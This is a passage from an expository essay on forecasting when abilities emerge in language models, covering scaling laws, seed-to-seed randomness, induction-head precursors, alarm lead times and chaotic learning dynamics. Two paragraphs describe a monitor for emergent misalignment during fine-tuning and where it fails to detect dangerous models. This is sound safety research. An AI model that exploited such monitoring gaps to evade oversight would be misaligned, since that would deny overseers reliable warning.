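Many later forecasts work in two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss from compute, and a second curve then predicts the score from the loss. Hu and colleagues describe the usual second step as a logistic curve, which can be written as

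score = b + g/(1 + e^(k(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here b is the chance level, g is the total gain, ℓ₀ is the loss at which half of the gain has occurred, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and a steep curve magnifies it.

### Fine-tuning to find the threshold early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to locate the threshold before any model reaches it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss than ordinary ones, and that more examples move this turning point further. They described the pattern with two formulas:

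score = B + A·max(T(n) − ℓ, 0)

T(n) = k·(log n)^g + C

T(n) is the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on n examples, B is the score before that point, and A is the slope after it. The constants k, g and C are fitted to results from many fine-tuned models. Reducing n to the small number of worked examples in a normal prompt then gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formulas to versions of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, saved while its 3-billion-parameter model was training. Almost all of these versions performed at chance. They then tested the predictions on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the loss predicted for the turning point was within 0.1 of the true value. The method worked with models trained using 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed on MMLU. The figure was 3.9 for the mathematics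 test GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 in loss can be large or small, depending on where a model lies on the loss curve. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would start to solve hard programming problems. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the forecast. At that scale, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponds to more than a fourfold difference in size.

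Snell and colleagues contrast their short lead with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, which relied on models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's longer lead is less surprising given that it had planned its training for predictability, was forecasting an ability that had already begun to appear in small models, and used a score fine enough to register small gains. The case is good evidence for long-range forecasts of a curve that is already rising, but little evidence about curves that are still flat. The hint method has since worked across the same compute gap in one case where the curve was still flat.

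### More careful measurement in 2026

Hu and colleagues built a forecasting network that nearly halved the error of logistic curves. It uses the past scores of a training run, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate pieces of text. A logistic curve uses only the average loss, which can be the same for two models that predict different parts of the text well.

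Hu and colleagues removed inputs to see which ones mattered. About 90% of the improvement came from learning how past score curves behave, and the other 10% from the separate probabilities. Replacing these probabilities with their average was no better than leaving them out. Du and colleagues found that loss predicts ability, but they trained all their models on one mixture of text. The 144 runs that Hu and colleagues learned from used 24 datasets, and the same average loss may mean something different for each one.

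The network also gives each forecast a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 77.6% of the time. After seeing the first fifth of two training runs, the network correctly predicted which would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. It was also more accurate than the curves on 13 tasks left out of its training, even though the curves had been fitted to those tasks.

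The test most relevant to changing structure used models unlike those the network had learned from. Some had up to 12 billion parameters, while the models in the training data had at most one billion. Another, OLMo-Hybrid, combines the attention layers of a transformer with recurrent layers, which process text in sequence and carry information forward. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on these models as on familiar ones. The network still had the lowest error of all the methods. Data, size and architecture changed together, so the test cannot show how much of the extra difficulty came from structure.

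Forecasts of the loss also depend on careful experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues obtained an accurate scaling law from small models only after trying hundreds of training settings per model size. They tested its predictions on models with 268 million parameters. Choosing the best settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error of these predictions. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training reduced this error by 98%.

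Small models need such a thorough search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is practical because one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Thorough tuning did not remove the limit on how far the law could extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate sets of runs and found that the curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger scales, mainly because the estimated floor E varied a great deal between sets. Small models are so far above the floor that they provide little information about it. The fitted laws predicted well over roughly a tenfold increase in size, but beyond that the forecasts became steadily less certain.

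### When equal loss means equal ability

Lourie and colleagues forecast loss because they expect ability to follow from it. The main evidence is in Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They studied more than 6,000 saved versions of language models and changed one feature at a time to see what alters the relation between loss on general text and loss on test questions. The relation had the same form throughout:

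ℓ_test ≈ K·(ℓ_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

K and κ are fitted constants, and the two E terms are the lowest losses a model could reach on each kind of material. Changing the size of the model, the length of text it can read at once or the usual training settings left the curve almost unchanged. So did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a very different design that carries a compressed running memory of the text. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. The following losses are averages over several sets of text or questions, for models with about 420 million parameters:

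| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two Mamba models have nearly equal losses on general text, but their losses on test answers differ by 0.87. Switching from Mamba to Llama changes the loss on test answers by 0.16 with one training text and by 0.03 with the other.

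Lourie and colleagues checked this correspondence for another structural change. They moved a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, from after each processing block to before it. On several simple tasks, both designs followed a common trend of accuracy against loss.

If this holds generally, a forecaster can still predict capabilities when the structure changes, as long as the data stay the same. The forecaster would only need to track the loss, without a separate theory of what each new design can do. The loss would still need forecasting, and each design may reduce it at a different rate. Changes in structure would therefore make prediction more work, but would not require a different kind of prediction.

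There are several reasons not to extend the result that far. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not accuracy, and their curve fits Mamba's results on ARC Challenge even though that model never scored above chance. The curve doesn't cover the step from the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice score, where Schaeffer and colleagues found that most predictability disappears. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which different designs with equal training loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

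The researchers also changed the structure only between runs and used only conventional learning rules. They mention one exception, earlier work that made a network deeper during training, using its existing layers to initialise the new ones, and found a markedly different relation between loss and accuracy. Changing the structure during learning may therefore break the correspondence between loss and accuracy, even though changing it between runs does not.

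In many coupled systems, the data also change. A network that controls a moving cart affects the inputs it receives next, so changing its wiring changes its data. Loss is also no help in predicting the performance of hyperagents, the self-editing programs described earlier, because the weights of the underlying language model never change. The model's loss on a fixed text stays constant while the program around it gets better or worse at its tasks.

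### Thresholds and the jumps that remain

Critics of the measurement view reply that people often care about the threshold itself. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a nearly correct account number sends money to the wrong person. Snell and colleagues note that the quantity policymakers care about most may also be discontinuous. Showing that a smoother score exists does not help someone who needs to know when a system will first succeed.

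Defenders can answer that the smooth measure helps to predict the threshold. If users need ten-token answers to be right 90% of the time, the formula p^L implies that the model must get each token right about 99% of the time, and one can extrapolate p to find when it will. But this prediction is sensitive to small errors in p. For an answer of 100 tokens, p = 0.97 gives an accuracy of 5% and p = 0.99 gives 37%. A forecast of p that is off by two percentage points can therefore be useless for predicting whether long answers will be right, so the date of a model's first success on a long task remains quite uncertain even with a smooth measure.

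Other jumps remain even when researchers change the score. Snell and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. The MMLU result agrees with the threshold that Du and colleagues observed. Lourie and colleagues cite the finding that only 39% of tasks scale reliably, and conclude that a well-chosen score can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to.

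*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measurements of what happens inside a model, as they suggested, and still reports discontinuous behaviour. Internal measurements may also explain why fine-tuning makes a jump appear earlier, which Snell and colleagues could not explain. Fine-tuning might speed up a reorganisation that the network would have undergone later, or it might bring out an existing ability that ordinary prompts do not reach.

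## The view that timing is random but can be forecast from causes inside the network

Two networks with the same design, training data and training settings can still end up with different abilities. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Five runs reached nearly the same quality, while the other three ended clearly worse. A scaling law would predict the same result for all eight, because their size, data and computing power were equal.

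Some researchers accept that the timing is random and look inside each network for precursors of the ability. Before training starts, a forecaster can give only odds. During training, precursors may show when a particular run will acquire the ability, but with less warning. The evidence for this view concerns how certain forecasts can be and how far ahead they can be made.

### How one design can succeed and fail

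When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the starting weights and the order of the data can determine which one the network finds.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, demonstrate this with English grammar. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Of 80 six-layer networks that differed only in random seed, most scored 100% on such sentences and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few mastered either rule.

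Addition produced a similar split. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for networks that could add the longer numbers and one for networks that mostly could not. As network size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

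A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose that successful networks score 90%, failed ones score 5%, and each increase in size adds 15 points to the chance of success:

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 69% | 90% |

Developers usually train one network per size, so they see a single draw from each row. Any change in their results will be a jump between 5% and 90%, even though the underlying odds change steadily. In 47% of such series, a larger network will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

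This may also explain why some trends reverse. As Zhao and colleagues widened their networks, average accuracy on a counting task first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

Exact-match scoring could have created the two peaks, so the researchers also scored each network by its loss on the hardest token of each answer. This loss changes smoothly when the network's predictions do, and it still had two peaks. Two peaks also appeared in a test of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and resumed training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near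 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models near 0% could not answer in the required format, so the split mostly reflects format rather than knowledge. The overall training loss had only one peak, which explains how scaling laws can predict the loss while an ability varies at random.

Addition still had abrupt thresholds despite the role of chance. Highly successful runs first appeared when networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a forecaster with one run per size could easily overestimate the minimum size the task requires.

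Forecasting the odds of success is possible but requires many runs. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for an estimate from 200 runs.

The variation matters less for broad averages. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released with many versions saved during training. Average test scores were generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in loss. On individual questions, however, models with different seeds agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical answers.

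### Attention patterns that cause the jump

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines the same range of Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each, but follows one small task at a time. In the copying task, a model reads a string, then reads it again without its last token and must supply that token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. In the runs shown, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart.

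Some of the model's attention heads changed at the same time. An attention head is a part of a transformer that sets how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

The researchers tested whether these patterns cause the ability by patching, which means copying part of one network's internal state into another. They ran the last saved version that lacked the ability with a single head's attention pattern copied from the next version. After trying every head, they chose the 16 that most changed the probability of the right answer and patched all 16 at once. This recovered most of the difference between the two versions. Patching also produced the ability early in three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a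 numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

The test is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example they used to measure the recovery. They also repeated the selection for several copying examples and compared the heads chosen for each pair of examples. On average, 23% of the heads chosen for either example in a pair were chosen for both, against about 5% expected by chance. The mechanism is therefore only partly shared between examples.

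Artificial tasks, where the correct attention pattern is known, give clearer evidence. In one, transformers had to predict a row of coloured cells from earlier rows, and each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct three cells, learning began almost at once.

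These experiments identify a cause, but patching cannot forecast the jump because it uses patterns from a version of the network that already has the ability. A forecaster needs a part of the network that forms before the jump.

### The precursor of induction

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada". A language model can predict "Lovelace" by copying from the earlier passage, even if the name never appeared in its training data. This ability, called induction, normally requires two attention heads in different layers. In an early layer, a previous-token head carries information from each token to the next, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head matches the second "Ada" with that record and raises the probability of "Lovelace".

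*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers. Early in training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context as induction heads formed. Previous-token heads formed before the induction heads.

Previous-token heads come before induction and are part of its cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses an experiment that built the previous-token step into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use their context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier.

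The training settings alone already give a good estimate of the date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before induction heads form, B is the number of passages the model reads per update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. The predicted and observed formation times, measured in tokens of training text, had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to seven billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

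This forecast can be made before training starts, but it is the same for every seed. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their configurations with three seeds each and found that the timing varied little between seeds. So for induction, there is only a modest amount of randomness left for a forecast of an individual run to explain.

### Correlation, lead time and false alarms

The correlation between when an alarm goes off and when an ability appears measures only whether runs with earlier alarms also acquire the ability earlier. An alarm that always went off at the moment the ability appeared would correlate perfectly and give no warning. The usual measure is rank correlation, which equals 1 when ranking the runs by alarm time gives the same order as ranking them by when they acquire the ability.

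Lead time measures how early a warning comes. Sounding the alarm at the first step of every run gives a long lead time, but it also gives a false alarm in every run where the ability never appears. A useful forecast has to do well on correlation, lead time and false alarms together. Forecasters in other fields already work this way. For example, *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) fixes the share of icy episodes that an alarm must catch, then compares lead times and false alarms.

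In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that detects dangerous models accurately but rarely gives early warning. They studied models that start to behave badly on unrelated topics after further training on narrow harmful examples, such as risky financial advice. The monitor, which reads the model's internal activity, missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the bad behaviour crossed the researchers' limit, 16 at the same saved version, and four afterwards, giving a median lead time of zero. They therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run fuller tests.

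A warning sign can also appear long before a change without showing when the change will happen. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. An indicator of when the network's internal states can first separate into clusters had fired by step 100, about 8,400 steps before accuracy on new examples rose. The delay depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. By Yang's fitted formula, halving the weight decay makes the delay about 2.3 times as long. With no weight decay, none of three runs got past memorising. The indicator can show that a change has become possible, but predicting when it will happen also requires knowing the learning rule.

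### Forecasting individual runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested an alarm for induction against all three standards. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds, trained on an artificial language in which sequences repeat. Howe counted induction as present once repetition improved a network's predictions by 2 nats (making the right token about seven times as probable) at two checks in a row. The networks met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

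The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10. Its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival of induction, and its median lead time was 975 steps, roughly 15% of the way to induction. A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation when Howe chose its threshold with hindsight, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it was detecting a jump already in progress.

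Networks improved slightly at copying before the jump, but the timing of these early gains did not help predict when the jump would occur either (rank correlation −0.03). A partial-credit score can therefore rise smoothly and still be a poor predictor of when an ability will appear in a particular run.

To measure false alarms, Howe set up 15 runs in which induction could not form. Ten used the same language without repetition, so there was nothing to copy, and five used networks with only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

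Howe then used half of the 30 successful runs to set a margin of error and predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did in all 15 of the other runs.

Howe recorded the rule in a public code repository before the runs for two blind tests existed. The first test used wider networks and a language with less repetition, and the forecast was right in all 10 runs. The second used a different artificial language, and the forecast was right in 9 of 10 runs. Six new blocked runs produced no false alarms. No outside body registered the predictions, but fixing the rule in advance makes these results much stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards.

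### From an alarm to a date

The fixed interval would have failed if Howe had changed how fast the networks learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, the amount of data per update, made it 2.35 times as long. The gap was a more stable proportion of the total time. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the way to induction, which gives the rule

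step of emergence ≈ step of alarm / 0.843

The proportional rule therefore predicts emergence near step 5,930 for an alarm at step 5,000. The earlier rule, which adds a fixed gap of 975 steps, predicts 5,975, so the first two blind tests provided little evidence for choosing between them. The predictions differ more when learning is slower. For an alarm at step 15,000, the fixed gap gives 15,975 and the proportional rule gives about 17,800.

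The proportion varied from 0.739 to 0.898, so Howe set the forecast interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from about steps 5,550 to 6,800. In a third blind test, with a learning rate Howe had not used before, the interval contained the true date in all five runs.

Five runs is a small sample, and the proportional interval is wide. It covers 1,250 steps in this example, while the dates of all 30 original runs fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Someone who already knew the usual date for that configuration would gain little precision from it. The 300-step interval is far more informative about a single run, but it works only if the pace of learning stays close to that of the runs used to set it. Howe does not know why the proportion is near 0.84, or whether it would be the same for other abilities.

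### Where the alarms failed

The lack of false alarms depended on the language. In the first language Howe used, previous-token heads are useful only when sequences repeat, so they did not form in the runs without repetition, though Howe had expected them to. Those runs were an easy test for the alarm because their highest score was 0.061, far below the threshold of 0.10.

Howe next designed a language to trigger false alarms. The next token now depended partly on the token before the current one, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not anything repeated. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not form, between steps 650 and 4,400. Induction needs a previous-token head, but a network can develop one for another purpose. In that case, the head's appearance is weak evidence that induction will follow.

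A combined alarm, which required both a previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same check, solved this problem. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten successful runs, its timing had a rank correlation of 1.000 with that of induction, and it came a median of 1,900 steps earlier. Howe specified the combination before the test but already knew what kind of trap it had to avoid, and other languages may contain different ones.

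Across all experiments, with the right alarm for each language, none of the 33 blocked runs produced a false alarm. Even if those runs were a random sample of the cases that matter, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level.

Howe's study of grokking, which covered 466 runs on two kinds of task, arithmetic with remainders and recognising handwritten digits, found more failures. When the training procedure was unchanged, a forecaster that combined several internal measurements did well, with a median lead time of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the network could handle new examples. But thresholds fitted on either kind of task did not work on the other.

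For one set of arithmetic runs, Howe found no forecaster that kept false alarms at or below 5%. The blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump. Another measurement that needed no labelled examples at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs. Howe concluded that it had largely been detecting changes to the training procedure.

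Monitors that had worked well also failed when the training recipe changed. In ordinary runs on handwritten digits, the overall size of the weights is a good indicator of when grokking will happen. Howe's altered runs held that size at levels where ordinary networks never learn to handle new examples, yet these networks did. A monitor based on weight size then had a median lead time of zero. The combined forecaster also lost its lead time, because the new recipe disturbed the measurements that had protected it from false alarms.

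A simpler monitor, which measured only what the network had learned, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones. Howe's best compromise combined this monitor with a range of workable weight sizes taken from earlier experiments on the causes of grokking, and it still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the new recipe. After the change, knowledge of the mechanism was more useful than a threshold fitted to past runs, although Howe had to know which part of the mechanism the new recipe would affect.

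### Larger models and other abilities

Howe's forecasts for individual language models all concern one ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. The previous-token head also appeared before induction in seven series of larger public models, which came from three families and had up to about a billion parameters. But those series contain one run per configuration, so they can't be used to test whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds. Pythia now has ten seeds at several sizes, but its saved versions near the transition come from steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which are too far apart to measure small differences in timing.

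In a large model, the warning may also be short relative to the full training run. Xu (2026) found in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training in three models of roughly a billion parameters. If Howe's proportion applied there, the warning would come before the ability by only about 0.3% of the full run. That could still be days of work for a large developer, but it is far less notice than a forecast made from smaller models would give.

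The parts of a network that produce an ability may change after they form. Xu compared the early induction heads with those in the finished models and found that only about a third of the combined set appeared in both. Someone monitoring particular heads could therefore lose track of the ability. Tracking the strongest head at each check should avoid this. Abilities can also fade. One Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost induction late in training.

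A monitor can fail completely when applied to a new model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied theirs to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous version. Refitting it to that model's own training runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Without refitting, the monitor worked much better on Phi-4, a model of the same size, so size alone does not explain the failure.

Developers of the largest models usually train one model at a time, so they have no collection of blocked runs on which to measure false alarms. Howe also acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Researchers must first name the ability and work out what produces it, which they have done for induction but for few other abilities.

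Even for induction, the timing rule assumes that the pace of learning stays the same after the alarm. Howe varied the learning rate between runs. Suppose the learning rate halves during a run, just after an alarm at step 5,000, and this lengthens the remaining 930 steps by the same factor as it lengthened the gap in Howe's experiments. Induction would then arrive near step 7,100, after the forecast interval has ended. A forecaster who knew about the change in advance could correct for it. In coupled change, though, the learning rate may depend on the state the network reaches after the alarm, so the forecaster would have to predict that state too.

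## The view that changing rules make prediction harder in kind

Forecasts based on past runs, such as Howe's, assume that the rule behind those runs still applies. Some researchers expect prediction to become harder in kind when the system's own state changes the rule. The future state and the future rule then depend on each other, so the forecaster can't work out either one first.

The most detailed dynamical case comes from Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They point out that scientists since Newton have usually modelled nature with fixed laws, whereas a living cell seems to alter its own instructions, because its genes determine which proteins it makes and those proteins switch genes on and off. They study open-ended evolution, the continual production of novelty, and measure how much of it small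 artificial systems produce. This bears on prediction only indirectly.

### A rule that depends on the state

Adams and colleagues used cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life. Each of theirs is a row of cells with its ends joined in a ring, and each cell holds 0 or 1. At every step, a cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule's number is its list of outputs read as a binary number:

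| Pattern (left, centre, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under Rule 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A row of w cells has 2ʷ possible states. Under a fixed rule, a given state always leads to the same next state, so the row must start repeating within 2ʷ steps. This limit, the recurrence time, is 128 steps for seven cells.

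Adams and colleagues divide a system into two interacting parts, an "organism" and an "environment". The organism shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, continues without repeating for longer than the recurrence time. It shows *innovation* if none of the 256 rules, applied unchanged, could produce its sequence of states from any starting state. A system that switches between two rules may innovate and still repeat itself after a few steps. They call an organism open-ended only if it meets both conditions.

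They compared three ways of changing the organism's rule. The environment is a second row with a fixed rule of its own, except in the noise version, where random numbers take its place:

- **State-dependent:** the next rule depends on the organism's present rule, its state and the environment's state.
- **Environment only:** the environment has eight cells, which spell out the organism's next rule. The organism's own state has no influence.
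- **Noise:** each of the eight outputs flips with a probability of 50% at every step, which amounts to drawing a new rule at random.

In the state-dependent version, the program counts how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the organism and in the environment. The rule's output for a pattern flips if the pattern is present in the organism and makes up at least as large a share of the patterns there as in the environment. Adams and colleagues give an example with an organism of four cells, an environment of six, and Rule 30 in force. Only the pattern 101 meets both conditions, so its output changes from 0 to 1 and Rule 30 becomes Rule 62. The new rule can produce a different state. For instance, a ring in state 1011 becomes 0010 under Rule 30 but 0110 under Rule 62. The resulting state is used in the next comparison and so helps determine the next rule.

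This loop has the same form as the equation for Rₜ₊₁ in coupled change, but it covers only part of coupled change. The cells do not learn, and each keeps the same two neighbours, so the experiment isolates state-dependent rules from changes in structure.

### How often novelty continued

Adams and colleagues sampled many combinations of starting states and rules. The table gives the percentage of runs that were open-ended. The state-dependent figures are for environments the same width as the organism.

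| Organism's rule | 3 cells | 4 cells | 5 cells | 6 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State-dependent | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.41 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| Environment only | 42.47 | 11.54 | 10.43 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| Noise | 7.42 | 1.05 | 2.76 | 0.0052 | 0.00047 |

The zeros for fixed rules follow from the definitions. Among the changing rules, the state-dependent version did worst with three and four cells and best with seven. With eight cells, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs under the other two methods. They conclude that only state-dependent rules keep producing novelty as systems grow.

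Open-ended runs were more common in larger environments. As the environment's width increased from half the organism's width to two and a half times that width, the share of open-ended runs rose from zero to 5.34% for seven-cell organisms and from zero to 28.14% for three-cell organisms.

The methods plausibly differ because an eight-cell environment under a fixed rule usually repeats long before its limit of 256 steps, and if it alone sets the organism's rules, those repeat too. In the state-dependent version, the same environment can lead to different rules at different times, because the organism's state and present rule also matter. Most of the rules that these organisms used soon settle into a uniform or repeating pattern if left unchanged, so the novelty did not come from unusually complex rules.

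The numbers are only weak evidence for the conclusion about growth. The state-dependent percentages fall from 3.41 to 0.03 and then rise to 1.06, so they show no clear trend over these few widths. The environments also differed in size, because the environment-only version always had eight cells. For four-cell organisms with eight-cell environments, where the comparison is fair, 2.94% of state-dependent runs were open-ended, compared with 11.54% when the environment alone set the rule. The noise row uses a different measure because random runs have no fixed repeating cycle. For those runs, Adams and colleagues counted the steps until all the cells held the same value.

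### Novelty and unpredictability

A system can keep producing new states forever and still be easy to predict. A counter that adds one every second never repeats, but anyone can work out what it will show tomorrow. The noise version is hard to predict, since nobody can guess its next rule with better odds than one in 256, yet at seven cells it had by far the fewest open-ended runs. The state-dependent organisms involve no chance, so anyone who knows both rows and both rules can calculate the next step exactly. Critics of this view add that the two rows together form one larger system with a fixed rule.

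The experiment shows that an organism's past can be a poor guide to its future for someone who watches only the organism. Under a fixed rule, a forecaster who has seen a state once knows what follows it. But if the organism runs for more than 2ʷ steps without falling into a cycle, it must return to an earlier state and then move to a different next state. The forecaster then also needs to know the current rule or the environment. Collecting that information takes more work, and the forecast is less certain without it.

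The innovation test adds little to this, because almost every run passed it. At seven cells, 97.14% of state-dependent runs and 99.97% of the others counted as innovative. Adams and colleagues say that one could, and perhaps should, compare the organisms with systems under any fixed rule, including rules that read more than three cells. They would expect to find less innovation that way. A fixed rule that read the whole row could reproduce any history in which each state is always followed by the same next state.

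A more direct measure of predictability is sensitivity to small changes. Adams and colleagues flipped one cell at the start of a run and counted how many cells differed later. The faster the differences spread, the sooner a small error in what the forecaster knows makes the forecast wrong. Open-ended runs tended to be more sensitive, which supports the view that they are harder to predict far ahead. But organisms whose rules came from the environment alone were generally more sensitive than state-dependent ones, so feedback from state to rule does not seem to be the main reason prediction is difficult.

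### Learners that chase each other

Better evidence for a limit on prediction comes from learners that adapt to one another. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who repeatedly play rock–paper–scissors. Each player has a probability for every move and gradually raises the probability of moves that do better than average:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ·(uᵢ − ū)

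Here xᵢ is the probability of move i, and ẋᵢ is its rate of change. uᵢ is the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current mix, and ū is the player's average payoff over all three moves. The opponent's probabilities change by the same kind of formula, so uᵢ keeps changing too. If Alice often plays rock, Bob learns to play paper, which raises Alice's payoff from scissors, and Bob then has to adjust again.

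When a tie is worth nothing, the players cycle regularly through their strategies. Sato and colleagues then gave one player a small gain from each tie and the other an equal loss. When a tie was worth a quarter of a win, three of the five starting points they tabulated led to chaos, and when it was worth half a win, four did. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. A small change in the starting point can also determine whether play is chaotic or regular. With ties worth a quarter of a win, the game was chaotic if the first player began by playing paper 3% of the time and regular if that player began with 4%, with scissors making up the difference.

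How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on how fast errors grow. In the most chaotic of the runs with ties worth 0.25, errors grew at an average rate of 0.049 per unit of time, so they doubled about every 14 units. If a forecaster knows the starting probabilities to within one part in a million, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 0.1, the forecast lasts about 235 units. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would add only about 141 units. Enough precision could in principle extend the forecast to any length, but large gains in precision extend it only slightly.

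Sato and colleagues also suspect that prediction gets harder when the learners are more intelligent. If one player learns in a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate it will exploit it, so the pattern is unlikely to last. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in chaos or at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

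### Chaos in more complicated games

Chaos is possible even in games with only two moves per player, as *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports. To see how common it is in larger games, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 moves each and drew the payoffs at random. The players kept a running score for every move and favoured those with high scores. The scores of the moves were updated by

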